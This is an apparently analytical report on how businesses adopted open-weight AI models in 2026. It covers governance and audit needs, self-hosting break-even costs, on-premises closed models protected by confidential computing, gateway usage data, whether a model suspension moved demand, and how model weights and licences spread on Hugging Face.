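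Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless, so the company has to repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning. It also has to install security updates for the serving software. The company is responsible for its own logs, which may contain personal data, trade secrets or legal advice, so it has to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

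Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models without dealing with the risks. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 102 people at or advising organisations with at least 100 employees. When asked which of their models were open-weight, 27 percent of those who answered could not say with confidence. Most of those whose organisations ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

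An auditor would therefore probably first ask for an inventory, then for evidence that someone is responsible for each task the provider used to perform.

| Subject | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, version, download source and hash, with a record of any compression or fine-tuning |
| Licence | The terms as they stood at download, and a legal review of the planned use |
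| Tests | Results for the exact version in use, including misuse tests repeated after fine-tuning |
| Access | Who can use the model, and who can copy or replace its weights |
| Monitoring | Logs, retention periods, and alerts that staff have investigated |
| Changes | Who approved each update, and how to return to the previous version |
| Incidents | Who can shut the model down, and when they last practised doing so |

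### Keeping it current

A self-hosting company can keep using a tested version for as long as it likes. But better models appear every few months, so a company that doesn't upgrade falls behind, and upgrading takes work.

In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people working on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Marshall reports how those replacements went:

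| Result | Share of respondents whose companies replaced a model |
|---|---|
| Took almost no extra effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The 36 percent are part of the 70 percent. The survey did not separate self-hosted models from those that companies use through an API. Changing a self-hosted model also means repeating the memory calculation and perhaps buying hardware, and a company faces the same work when it first moves from a closed model to a self-hosted one.

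Fine-tuning adds work each time a company changes models. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping assistant, but accuracy did not improve enough. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because specialists have to repeat the work for every new model. This weakens one of the main arguments for open weights, which is that a business can adapt the model as much as it likes. The more it adapts the model, the more work it has to redo when it switches to another.

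### When self-hosting costs less

A company breaks even when the API fees it avoids equal the cost of its own machines. The monthly volume at which this happens, in millions of tokens, is

break-even volume = monthly fixed cost ÷ (API price − own running cost)

with both the price and the running cost given per million tokens.

GLM-4.5-Air, a Z.ai model with 106 billion parameters, fits at 8 bits on two 80 GB processors such as the H100. Blake reports that specialised rental companies charged a median of about $4.17 an hour for an H100 in August 2026. At that rate, two cost about $6,090 for a month of 730 hours. The rent normally includes electricity, and the company pays it whether or not the machine is busy, so each additional token adds almost nothing to the cost.

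Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Pan and colleagues assume two output tokens for every input token, which makes the average price $29.33 per million tokens. The break-even volume is then $6,090 ÷ $29.33, or about 208 million tokens a month.

A customer can also pay a host to run an open-weight model. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 in June. Input normally costs less than output, so $3.48 is a cautious upper estimate of the average price per million tokens. At that price, the company would have to process at least 1,750 million tokens a month for self-hosting to break even, more than eight times as many.

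Whether the two processors can produce that much depends on their speed. Pan and colleagues give 200 tokens per second for this model on two A100s, an older Nvidia processor. H100s are faster, and a machine handling many requests at once could produce many more tokens per second. The table therefore shows the cost per million tokens at both 200 and an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, for different levels of use.

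| Share of the month in use | At 200 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $11.58 | $2.32 |
| 50% | $23.17 | $4.63 |
| 20% | $57.92 | $11.58 |

When fully used, the machine is cheaper than Fable 5.2 at either speed. At 20 percent use and the lower speed, it costs almost twice as much as Fable 5.2. It is cheaper than the hosted open-weight price only if it runs at the higher speed and is busy for at least two-thirds of the month, including nights and weekends. A host has customers in many time zones to fill those hours.

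These figures leave out staff costs. If maintaining the model takes $5,000 of engineers' time a month, the break-even volume rises to about 378 million tokens against Fable 5.2. It rises to nearly 3,200 million against the hosted price, more than the machine could produce at either speed. Renting from one of the largest cloud companies, where an H100 cost about $7.89 an hour, would nearly double the hardware bill.

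The comparison with Fable 5.2 also favors self-hosting because it assumes that GLM-4.5-Air can do the work. A company would normally compare GLM-4.5-Air with a cheaper closed model for easy tasks, and would need a larger open-weight model for hard ones. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need at least 18 H100s, or 24 if the company rents whole servers of eight. That costs about $73,000 a month and breaks even with Fable 5.2 at about 2.5 billion tokens.

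The break-even volume also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. Many agents read far more than they write, and Anthropic's input tokens cost a fifth as much as its output tokens. With nine input tokens for every output token, the average price of Fable 5.2 falls to $11.20, and the break-even volume for the two-processor machine rises from 208 million tokens to about 544 million. The machine would also process this mix faster, since reading a token takes less computation than writing one.

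### A study of buying the hardware

Pan and colleagues calculated how many months purchased processors take to pay for themselves. They divided the processors' price by the monthly saving, which is the API bill for the same tokens minus the cost of electricity. Across nine open-weight models and the five closed models in their tables, the payback period ranged from 0.3 to 69 months.

The next table keeps their 2025 hardware prices and speeds but adds the two 2026 API prices used above. Break-even times are in months.

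| Open-weight model | Processors | Against GPT-5 (2025) | Against Claude 4 Opus (2025) | Against Fable 5.2 | Against hosted V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | One RTX 5090, $2,000 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Two A100s, $30,000 | 34 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2 | Sixteen A100s, $240,000 | 69 | 8.7 | 16 | 150 |

Payback time varies mostly with the model used for comparison. Kimi-K2's hardware pays for itself in less than nine months compared with using Claude 4 Opus, but takes more than twelve years compared with paying the hosted price, by which time the processors would be worthless. Only the smallest model's hardware pays for itself quickly against every price.

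Even these times assume that the processors run at full speed for eight hours every working day. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and say they can break even within three months, but they base that figure on the card's full capacity, about 127 million tokens a month for EXAONE. At 10 million tokens a month, the $2,000 card would take nearly seven months to pay for itself against Fable 5.2 and about five years against the hosted price.

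The hardware cost includes only the processors, not the servers that hold them, and Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future research. Despite these gaps, they seem right to conclude that control and legal compliance will often matter more than savings for large companies.

According to Blake, a company that buys H100s instead of renting them recovers the cost in 6 to 14 months if it uses them steadily and already has the capital, space, power and engineers. This comparison doesn't include APIs, which may still cost the company less per token than running its own processors.

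### How busy companies keep their processors

Few companies seem to use their processors as heavily as these calculations require. In VentureBeat's September survey, 81 percent of those running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. The result was similar throughout the summer, at 79 percent across the July, August and September surveys combined (385 respondents), according to 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026).

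机器之心 attributes the idleness partly to companies that bought processors during the shortage of the previous two years because they feared missing out. Their engineers and business teams then preferred closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not run on those processors, so the companies now pay for both the processors and the closed models. Some idle capacity is deliberate, since a company that wants quick answers at its busiest hour has to own more processors than it needs at other times.

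Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that already owns idle processors, because running an open-weight model on them costs little more than electricity and staff time. A company that has to buy or rent processors pays twice as much per token if they sit idle half the time. Many companies would not know their cost had doubled, because only 10 percent of the 102 respondents in September had a finance-approved figure for the return on their AI infrastructure.

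### Closed models on the customer's site

A business can also have a closed model installed on its own premises under contract. It gets a stronger model than it could download, and its data stays in the building, but the vendor keeps control of the weights.

Google began offering Gemini on customers' sites in August 2025. In the internet-connected version, Google supplies and manages the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The hardware has to match Google's list exactly. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies a Dell server that weighs 113 kg, draws up to 11 kilowatts, and has eight processors with 141 GB of memory each. A Google technician has to install the software on site.

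When the weights sit on a machine the customer owns, the vendor has to keep the customer from copying them. Encrypting the disk is not enough, because the weights have to be decrypted to run the model, and an administrator could then copy them from memory. Google therefore runs Gemini inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed-off parts of a server.

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who reads the memory from outside gets only scrambled data.
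2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The vendor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. This check is called remote attestation.
4. If they match, the vendor releases the key that decrypts the weights. If someone has altered the software to copy them, the fingerprint is different and the weights stay locked.

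SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google's system encrypts data during processing on both CPUs and GPUs. This protects the customer's prompts as well as Google's weights. Both protections depend on the chips being secure against someone who can open the case, so the weights could still leak from a customer's site if that security fails.

Google repeats the attestation check for as long as the model runs. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud's technical documentation. A customer of this version would have little protection against a suspension like the one in June. If a government ordered Google to stop serving foreigners, Google could presumably end the checks, and the model would stop within about half an hour. The customer's firewall also has to allow traffic to Google for management, attestation, model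 downloads and a "recitation check". An auditor would want to know what those connections carry.

Google offers another version for air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available there in October 2026. The platform also runs open-weight models from Mistral and Google's Gemma family, so a defence ministry could keep one as a fallback for Gemini. An air-gapped machine cannot report to Google every half hour, so Google depends more on local hardware, physical security and the contract.

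Google also plans to offer Gemini to European customers on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners operate. 葉 (2026) reports in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that these partners could run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and could block its updates. Twelve months would have been more than enough to outlast the June suspension. Google has not announced a launch date.

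Anthropic had no on-premises offer until 1 December 2026, when it and AWS announced that Claude would run in AWS AI Factories. The customer supplies the space, power and cooling, and AWS installs and operates the equipment, according to *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026). Staff use Claude through Bedrock as they would in the public cloud, and can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to use the local model. AWS is adding OpenAI's models to the same service, according to *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026). Two days after the Claude announcement, KBY Technologies could find no price or date for general availability (*Claude On Premises*, 2026).

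Banks and public authorities that are not allowed to send data outside their buildings could consider Claude for the first time, but Cornelißen points out that they would still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. Because AWS operates the equipment, the arrangement is further from self-hosting than Google's connected version, in which the customer at least owns the server.

In 2025, OpenAI engineers carried the weights of o3 by hand into a US national laboratory and installed them on an air-gapped supercomputer, according to *OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software* (Miller, 2025). Few customers could expect that service from OpenAI, but Cohere, a Canadian developer that concentrates on business customers, sells on-premise and air-gapped installation more routinely. Its Command models can run on as few as two GPUs, according to Prem AI's *Air-Gapped AI Solutions*, so they are an option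 for companies that could not house one of Google's certified servers.

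## Whether restrictions have moved enterprise demand

Businesses used open-weight models far more in late 2026 than a year earlier. There is much less evidence that they ran those models themselves, because most published figures count requests sent to other companies' servers. The June suspension probably wasn't the main cause of the rise, because usage began rising before Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and rose fastest after the model returned.

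### How far use has grown

Most of the evidence comes from gateways, services that let a customer's software reach many models through one API and whose operators can count the tokens that go to each model. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes such counts every month. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 11 percent of Vercel's tokens in April and 29 percent in June. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) puts the share at less than 10 percent in December 2025 and 56 percent in August 2026. According to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), the share passed 70 percent for the first time in the index published in October.

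Databricks, which sells data-management software to businesses, began publishing a similar index in November. The index draws on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a year of the company's own traffic. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's annual report, looks more broadly at company spending.

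| Source | What it counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | All tokens through its gateway | Under 10% in December 2025; 11% in April 2026; 29% in June; 36% in July; 56% in August; over 70% in the October index |
| Databricks | Tokens sent through its gateway to models that Databricks hosts | 7.3% in July 2026; about 33% in September; 30.9% in early November |
| OpenRouter | Tokens through its service | 31% in the week of 1 December 2025; 73% in the week of 9 November 2026; 78% in the week of 23 November |
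| Menlo Ventures | Use of AI models by enterprises | 11% in 2025; 19% in 2026 |

All four series rise, but their latest figures range from 19 to 78 percent, mostly because they cover different customers. Gateway users can switch models most easily. On Vercel's gateway, for example, changing the model takes one line of code. OpenRouter's rankings exclude large companies that buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, a bias that Tunguz (2026) points out.

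The Databricks customers look more like ordinary large businesses, but that series is also biased, because it leaves out traffic that customers send through the gateway to outside providers. If a company uses Claude under its own contract with Anthropic and GLM on Databricks' servers, only the GLM tokens count. The true open-weight share among these organisations is therefore probably below 30.9 percent.

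Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if enterprises appear to be staying with closed models, and its figure is the lowest of the four. It has also invested in OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many models. Its finding that the open-weight share rose is more convincing because it runs against its interest in Anthropic, the larger of the two.

Use of closed models grew even as open-weight models gained share. On Vercel's gateway, total volume grew 59 percent in July, while the closed-model share fell from 71 to 64 percent. If June's total volume was 100, closed-model volume rose from 71 to about 102, an increase of more than 40 percent. The same calculation for OpenRouter, from the first week of December 2025 to the last full week of November 2026, gives growth of about 15 times for closed models and more than 100 times for open-weight ones. Most of what open-weight models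 gained on these services was new work rather than work moved from closed models.

### Tokens and dollars

Open-weight models processed 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August but took only 14 percent of the spending. The difference is a matter of price. If open-weight models have a share q of tokens and a share r of spending, the average closed token costs

[(1 − r) ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [r ÷ q]

times as much as the average open-weight token. For August this is (0.86 ÷ 0.44) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.56), or about 7.8, the ratio that Vaughan-Nichols also reached.

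| Series | Share of tokens or use | Share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | About 6 times |
| Kitson on Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |
| OpenRouter, November | 73–78% | Just over 25% | About 8 to 10 times |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% | About 6 times |

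The ratio fell in July because customers began to buy more expensive open-weight models. Until then, most of the growth had come from DeepSeek's cheapest model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes more than 90 percent of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending to Moonshot and Z.ai. The two companies' new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost customers over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. This spending is better evidence of demand for capable open-weight models than the much larger change in token use.

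Vercel values every request at the developer's list price. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so the amounts they really paid could be divided differently.

Agents also inflate token counts because an agent calls a model many times to finish one job and sends its earlier work back each time. On OpenRouter, the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents made 21 percent of requests but used 79 percent of tokens. Their tokens cost 12 cents per million, compared with 41 cents for people's requests. A handful of companies can therefore shift the token share by several points by moving busy agents to a cheap model, even if thousands of other companies change nothing.

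Open models' share of spending, as measured by Menlo, stayed at 4 percent while their share of use rose from 11 to 19 percent. Enterprise spending on deploying AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion over the same year, so spending on open-weight models probably still grew several-fold. Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent.

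### How many businesses took part

Counts of companies show a smaller change than counts of tokens. In June, roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, can see which suppliers its American customers pay. Among those that bought any AI, the share paying a model-serving platform, which hosts open-weight models, rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Ramp would miss a business that uses the same models through its existing Amazon or Microsoft account, so these shares are probably too low, but a rise of 1.6 points is modest compared with the change on the gateways.

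Much of the Vercel traffic also comes from consumer products, which generated 43 percent of its tokens in June, compared with 46 percent for business products. When DeepSeek overtook Google in July, the change was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek's share more than tripled in a month. A developer who picks the cheapest adequate model for a free assistant is a Vercel customer, but people discussing enterprise adoption usually have organizations such as banks or hospitals in mind.

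The Databricks index counts every model provider a company has used since 20 July, even once. The share of companies that had used only one fell from 64 percent in July to 28 percent by 2 November. Part of that fall would have happened without any change in behaviour, because a company that tries a second provider's model for an afternoon leaves the single-provider group for good.

Heavy users seem to spread their work across many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites Vercel figures in which teams with 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while teams with more than 10 million used 35. For a team that already uses so many, adding an open-weight model is a small decision that does not require dropping another model.

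### Whether businesses run the models themselves

Nearly all the use described so far is hosted by outside providers. Vercel's main series covers four developers that serve their own models through the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. A company counted in that series has therefore sent its requests to a service run by a Chinese developer. This saves the company money, but for now it has replaced one outside supplier with another. Databricks counts only models on its own servers. The number of providers behind OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 during the year.

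None of these figures include self-hosted use, and a company that starts self-hosting can even make open-weight adoption look lower. If a business tests GLM-5.2 through a gateway and then installs it on its own machines, the gateway loses those open-weight tokens and its open-weight share falls. Spending surveys have a similar gap. Menlo Ventures (2025) left chips, inference and model serving out of its market estimate, although chips are the largest purchase a self-hosting company makes.

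Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosted inference, and hosting companies' own figures support this. Together AI says its traffic rose from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months. Fireworks says that more than 95 percent of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. Fine-tuning on private data is a common argument for self-hosting, but many companies are apparently willing to do it on someone else's servers.

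Two companies have built legal-technology models on open weights. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1 on a system it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, and moved document-review work to it from Claude. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 after years of customising closed models. Both companies can keep using their modified weights whatever happens to their former suppliers. But such models can run equally well on a hosting provider's servers or the company's own, so these announcements are evidence of a move to open weights and only weak evidence of a move to self-hosting.

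Companies' use of the GPUs they already had is more useful evidence. VentureBeat's surveys found that most organisations running AI in production left their GPUs idle at least half the time, and that this idleness stayed about the same during the summer. It should have fallen if the suspension had led many of these organisations to self-host, because idle GPUs would have been the quickest place to run the models. But the surveys were small, and a company could start using an open-weight model and still leave its GPUs idle at least half the time, so the surveys could have missed a modest increase in self-hosting.

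Deliveries of new servers would be limited evidence of whether restrictions have changed demand. Because delivery takes so long, buyers had decided before June on most of the servers that arrived in the second half of 2026. Orders would be better evidence, but they do not show what the buyer will run. A new server on a company's premises might train models, serve an open-weight one, or run Gemini or Claude under a vendor's control. Surveys that ask whether a company runs AI "on-premises" have the same problem unless they also ask which model it runs and who operates it. They should also ask about work in production, because a company can report a plan to move AI back in-house without committing to it.

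The shortage of skilled staff, which the suspension did not relieve, is another reason to doubt a rapid shift. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. More than a third preferred closed models, and the preference was growing, according to The Decoder. Technology chiefs cited faster improvement, limited in-house talent and data security. The survey came out in January, so the responses predate the suspension. Some buyers see data security as a reason to choose closed models, although vendors of self-hosted systems present it as their strongest argument.

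### What happened around 12 June

If the suspension drove companies to open-weight models, the trend in those models' share should have changed after 12 June. The dates do not fit this well.

| Date in 2026 | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| March | Chinese open-weight models begin a steep rise on OpenRouter |
| April | Open-weight share on Vercel is 11% |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
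| 16 June | Z.ai makes GLM-5.2 available by API |
| 24 June | Open-weight share on Vercel is 28.4% |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| July | Monthly share is 36% on Vercel and 7.3% on Databricks |
| 22 August | Share on Vercel reaches 62%, then a record |
| September | Share on Databricks peaks at about 33% |

*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) dates the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter from March, when they had only a small fraction of use. The rise began about three months before the suspension, but the date alone does not show how much of the growth came afterwards.

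On Vercel, the monthly average for June mixes eleven days before the suspension with nineteen days from 12 June onwards. The figure for 24 June, which Constellation Research reports, helps to separate them. Suppose the share had stayed at 15 percent until 11 June and only then jumped. To reach 29 percent for the month, it would have had to average

(30 × 29 − 11 × 15) ÷ 19 ≈ 37 percent

from 12 June to the end of the month. On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, it was 28.4 percent. The share must therefore have been close to its June average before the suspension, unless that Wednesday was unusual or the daily and monthly figures use different definitions. The calculation also treats every day as equally busy. A true daily series would settle the matter, but for a large jump to have happened, several of these conditions would have to fail together.

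Data from later months support the same conclusion. The Vercel share rose by about nine points a month between April and June, by seven in July, the month after the suspension, and by twenty in August, when customers had already had Fable 5 back for weeks.

The shifts in supplier share are also hard to explain by restrictions. Google, whose models no government had restricted, fell from nearly 40 percent of Vercel's tokens in April to 24 percent in June and 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1 percent to about a quarter. Anthropic, whose models had been restricted, kept about 30 percent of tokens in July and took 65 percent of spending, up from 61 percent in June.

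The closest thing to a visible effect came in June, when Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 to 61 percent and OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 percent. The open-weight share stayed below 4 percent. If the suspension caused any of this shift, most of the money went to another closed developer. But April's figures were similar, so the shift could be ordinary variation.

The early growth of GLM-5.2 may not show that the suspension moved enterprise demand. The model became available four days after the suspension, Z.ai advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw, and its daily volume on Vercel grew about fifty-fold by the end of June. But a new model starts from almost nothing, so fifty-fold growth in its first two weeks may only reflect a successful launch. The number of customers grew much faster than the number of tokens, which suggests that many of them were testing it. Some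 may have tried it because of the suspension, but GLM-5.2 also cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

### A delayed effect

Large companies move slowly, so a delayed rise in demand would still be consistent with the restriction hypothesis. A legal department may take two months to approve a Chinese model, in which case the Databricks figures give the hypothesis more support. The share there was 7.3 percent in July and more than four times that by September, which roughly matches such a delay.

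Other developments in those weeks could also have affected demand. Tunguz (2026) lists the July releases: DeepSeek V4 leaving preview, Inkling on the 15th, Kimi K3 on the 16th and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on the 19th. GLM-5.3 followed in late August. Open-weight models had also come closer to the frontier. In Tunguz's figures ending in August, the best open-weight model scored 47.5 percent as high as the best closed one in the first thirteen weeks and 70.9 percent as high in the last thirteen. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that both open and closed models can now handle tasks of less than eight hours.

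The average price American businesses paid per million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to Ramp data in Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of their use dropped from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. That drop includes moves to cheaper closed models as well as to open-weight ones, and worry about export controls would not explain switches from one American closed model to a cheaper one.

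After September the Databricks share stopped rising and settled at around 31 percent while OpenAI was cutting its prices steeply. Lower prices would be a reason to return for companies that had moved to save money, but not for those that had moved to protect themselves from another suspension. Le Monde Informatique rightly warns that the timing does not prove the price cuts caused the share to level off, which could also have happened because the easiest work had already moved.

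In Databricks' own coding tests, price no longer clearly separates closed models from open-weight ones. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 89.1 percent of tasks, but Luna cost 5 cents a task and Opus 5.5 cost $1.62. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 each completed slightly more, at 93.1 percent. A buyer who cares only about cost and quality now has good options of both kinds and will probably keep switching between them.

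### The teams that used Fable 5

Vercel's data on the suspension of Fable 5 come close to a natural experiment. When the model returned in July, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

This figure doesn't show whether the first customers left in protest. Suppose 100 teams tried Fable 5 during its four days in June. If all of them came back and 900 others joined during July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new, though nobody had left. If only 10 came back and 90 others joined, the share would be the same, but 90 percent of the original customers would have left. One would need to know how many of the June teams returned and what they used in the meantime.

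Even a low rate of return would need to be compared with other launches, because many people who use a model in its first four days are trying it out, and some would have left anyway. The model was also expensive. The teams that had been using Fable 5 had more direct experience of a suspension than anyone else. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that nine in ten of them had cut back by August, and that more of them switched to Anthropic's own Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model.

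### Customers outside the United States

Comparing regions would be a stronger test, because Lutnick's order targeted foreign nationals and an American company could reasonably expect to regain access first. If restrictions were a major cause, the open-weight share should have risen faster after June in Europe, Japan or Canada than in the United States.

Vercel and Databricks publish their shares as worldwide totals, so their figures cannot be used to compare American and foreign customers. Ramp's customers are American and form a rough control group. They had the least reason to fear exclusion because of their nationality, yet they too paid lower prices, used frontier models less and turned slightly more often to hosts of open-weight models. Something other than fear of exclusion clearly contributed to these changes in the United States. It is not yet known whether fear added to them elsewhere.

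The choice of models also hints that buyers cared more about price and coding ability than about political independence. A European company worried about dependence on foreign governments might be expected to choose Mistral, as some French politicians recommended in June, but the developers that gained most on the gateways were Chinese. DeepSeek and Z.ai more obviously offer a European buyer low prices and strong coding models than political independence. Databricks' list of the open-weight families in its index also includes no European one, though that may only reflect which models Databricks offers.

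### The reasons people give

Companies that explain why they chose open models mostly cite cost and suitability for their work. Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, said businesses do not need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results, and that specialising a strong open model can produce capable AI for less. Harvey said Tenet did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Nolan also cites control, including the assurance that a supplier will not use a company's data to train a competing product.

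Sellers give the same reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026), published two weeks after Fable 5 came back, described Together AI's case to businesses as savings, control and data sovereignty. "Control" might include protection from a suspension, but it could also mean the freedom to fine-tune a model or keep an old version. Such public statements are also weak evidence about motives, because companies have more reason to announce savings than distrust of a supplier they still use.

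Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in August that enterprise adoption was "still early" because many of the tools around models still had to be adapted to work with any model. If so, some of the later increase will come from better software, another cause to separate from the rest.

### Data that would separate the causes

The four main explanations predict different patterns, and the companies that run gateways already hold much of the data needed to test them.

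| Cause | What it should produce | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Moves that follow relative prices in both directions, mostly in routine, high-volume work | Weekly shares and prices by type of task, including the weeks after OpenAI's price cuts |
| Capability | Jumps when a strong open-weight model appears, in work that earlier ones did badly | Shares by type of task around the launches of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
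| Sovereignty | Moves to hosts at home or to a company's own machines, even at a higher price | Shares by the customer's country and by the country and owner of the server |
| Restriction | A break after 12 June among affected customers, at unchanged prices | Each customer's use in the weeks before and after the suspension |

For the last of these, a researcher could compare teams that used Fable 5 before 12 June with similar teams that had used only other models. If A is the open-weight share of the first group's tokens, B is that of the second, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the month before and the months after, the estimated effect is

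(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

If the first group went from 10 to 25 percent and the second from 10 to 22 percent, the suspension would account for about three points of the first group's 15-point increase, and factors that affected both groups would account for the other twelve. New models and falling prices affect both groups, so subtracting the second group's increase from the first's removes most of their influence.

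The method has two weaknesses here. Teams that adopt a model on its first day also tend to try every other new model, so the researcher would have to check that the two groups had followed similar trends after earlier launches. The second group also read the news, so if the suspension frightened everyone equally, the subtraction would remove that effect and the estimate would be too low. Repeating the comparison with foreign and American customers would help, since both saw the news but faced different risks.

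None of this would show a company leaving the gateway to run models on its own machines, but payment records could. Ramp sees what its customers pay AI developers, and could check whether those that were paying Anthropic in early June later spent more on rented GPUs and servers than those that were not.

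## How weights spread after publication

Almost everyone who runs a published model has to download it first. Hugging Face counts the downloads of each model, so researchers can follow a release from the developer's first upload to the copies other people make. These counts are useful because gateway and payment records contain little information about what people run on their own machines.

### From the first upload to a finished product

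A developer usually uploads the weights to its own Hugging Face account. Other people then upload exact copies, known as mirrors, and compressed versions that fit on cheaper machines. Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that a company compressed to 1.125 bits per parameter. The compressed version keeps about 90 percent of the original's ability, and its weights would take up less than 4 GB instead of 54 GB.

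Some people fine-tune the model for a particular task or merge its weights with another model's. Hosting companies load the original or a derivative onto their servers, and software companies build products on it. Customers may then see only the product's name. Thomson Reuters and Harvey disclosed which open-weight models they had adapted, but their customers would have struggled to find out otherwise. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 110 software projects that connect models that don't refuse requests to the messaging service Telegram, where the user sees only a chat window.

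Many people download another user's copy of a model instead of the developer's own upload. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per model per user per day. About 851,000 models, fewer than half of those on the site, accounted for 97.6 percent of downloads. For models created in the final year, the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, went to the account of a community group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 percent.

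Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while a rented cloud machine may download the same model every time it starts. Some programs also download old models automatically as part of their tests.

### Family trees, licences and documentation

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent models that uploaders declared. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models in five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct derivatives, of which 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. The remaining 128 models all descended from two of the fine-tuned ones.

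In 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually one with fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A company that reads only the derivative's licence could therefore break the original terms without knowing it.

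Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, since an uploader can pick a familiar licence from a list without reading the original.

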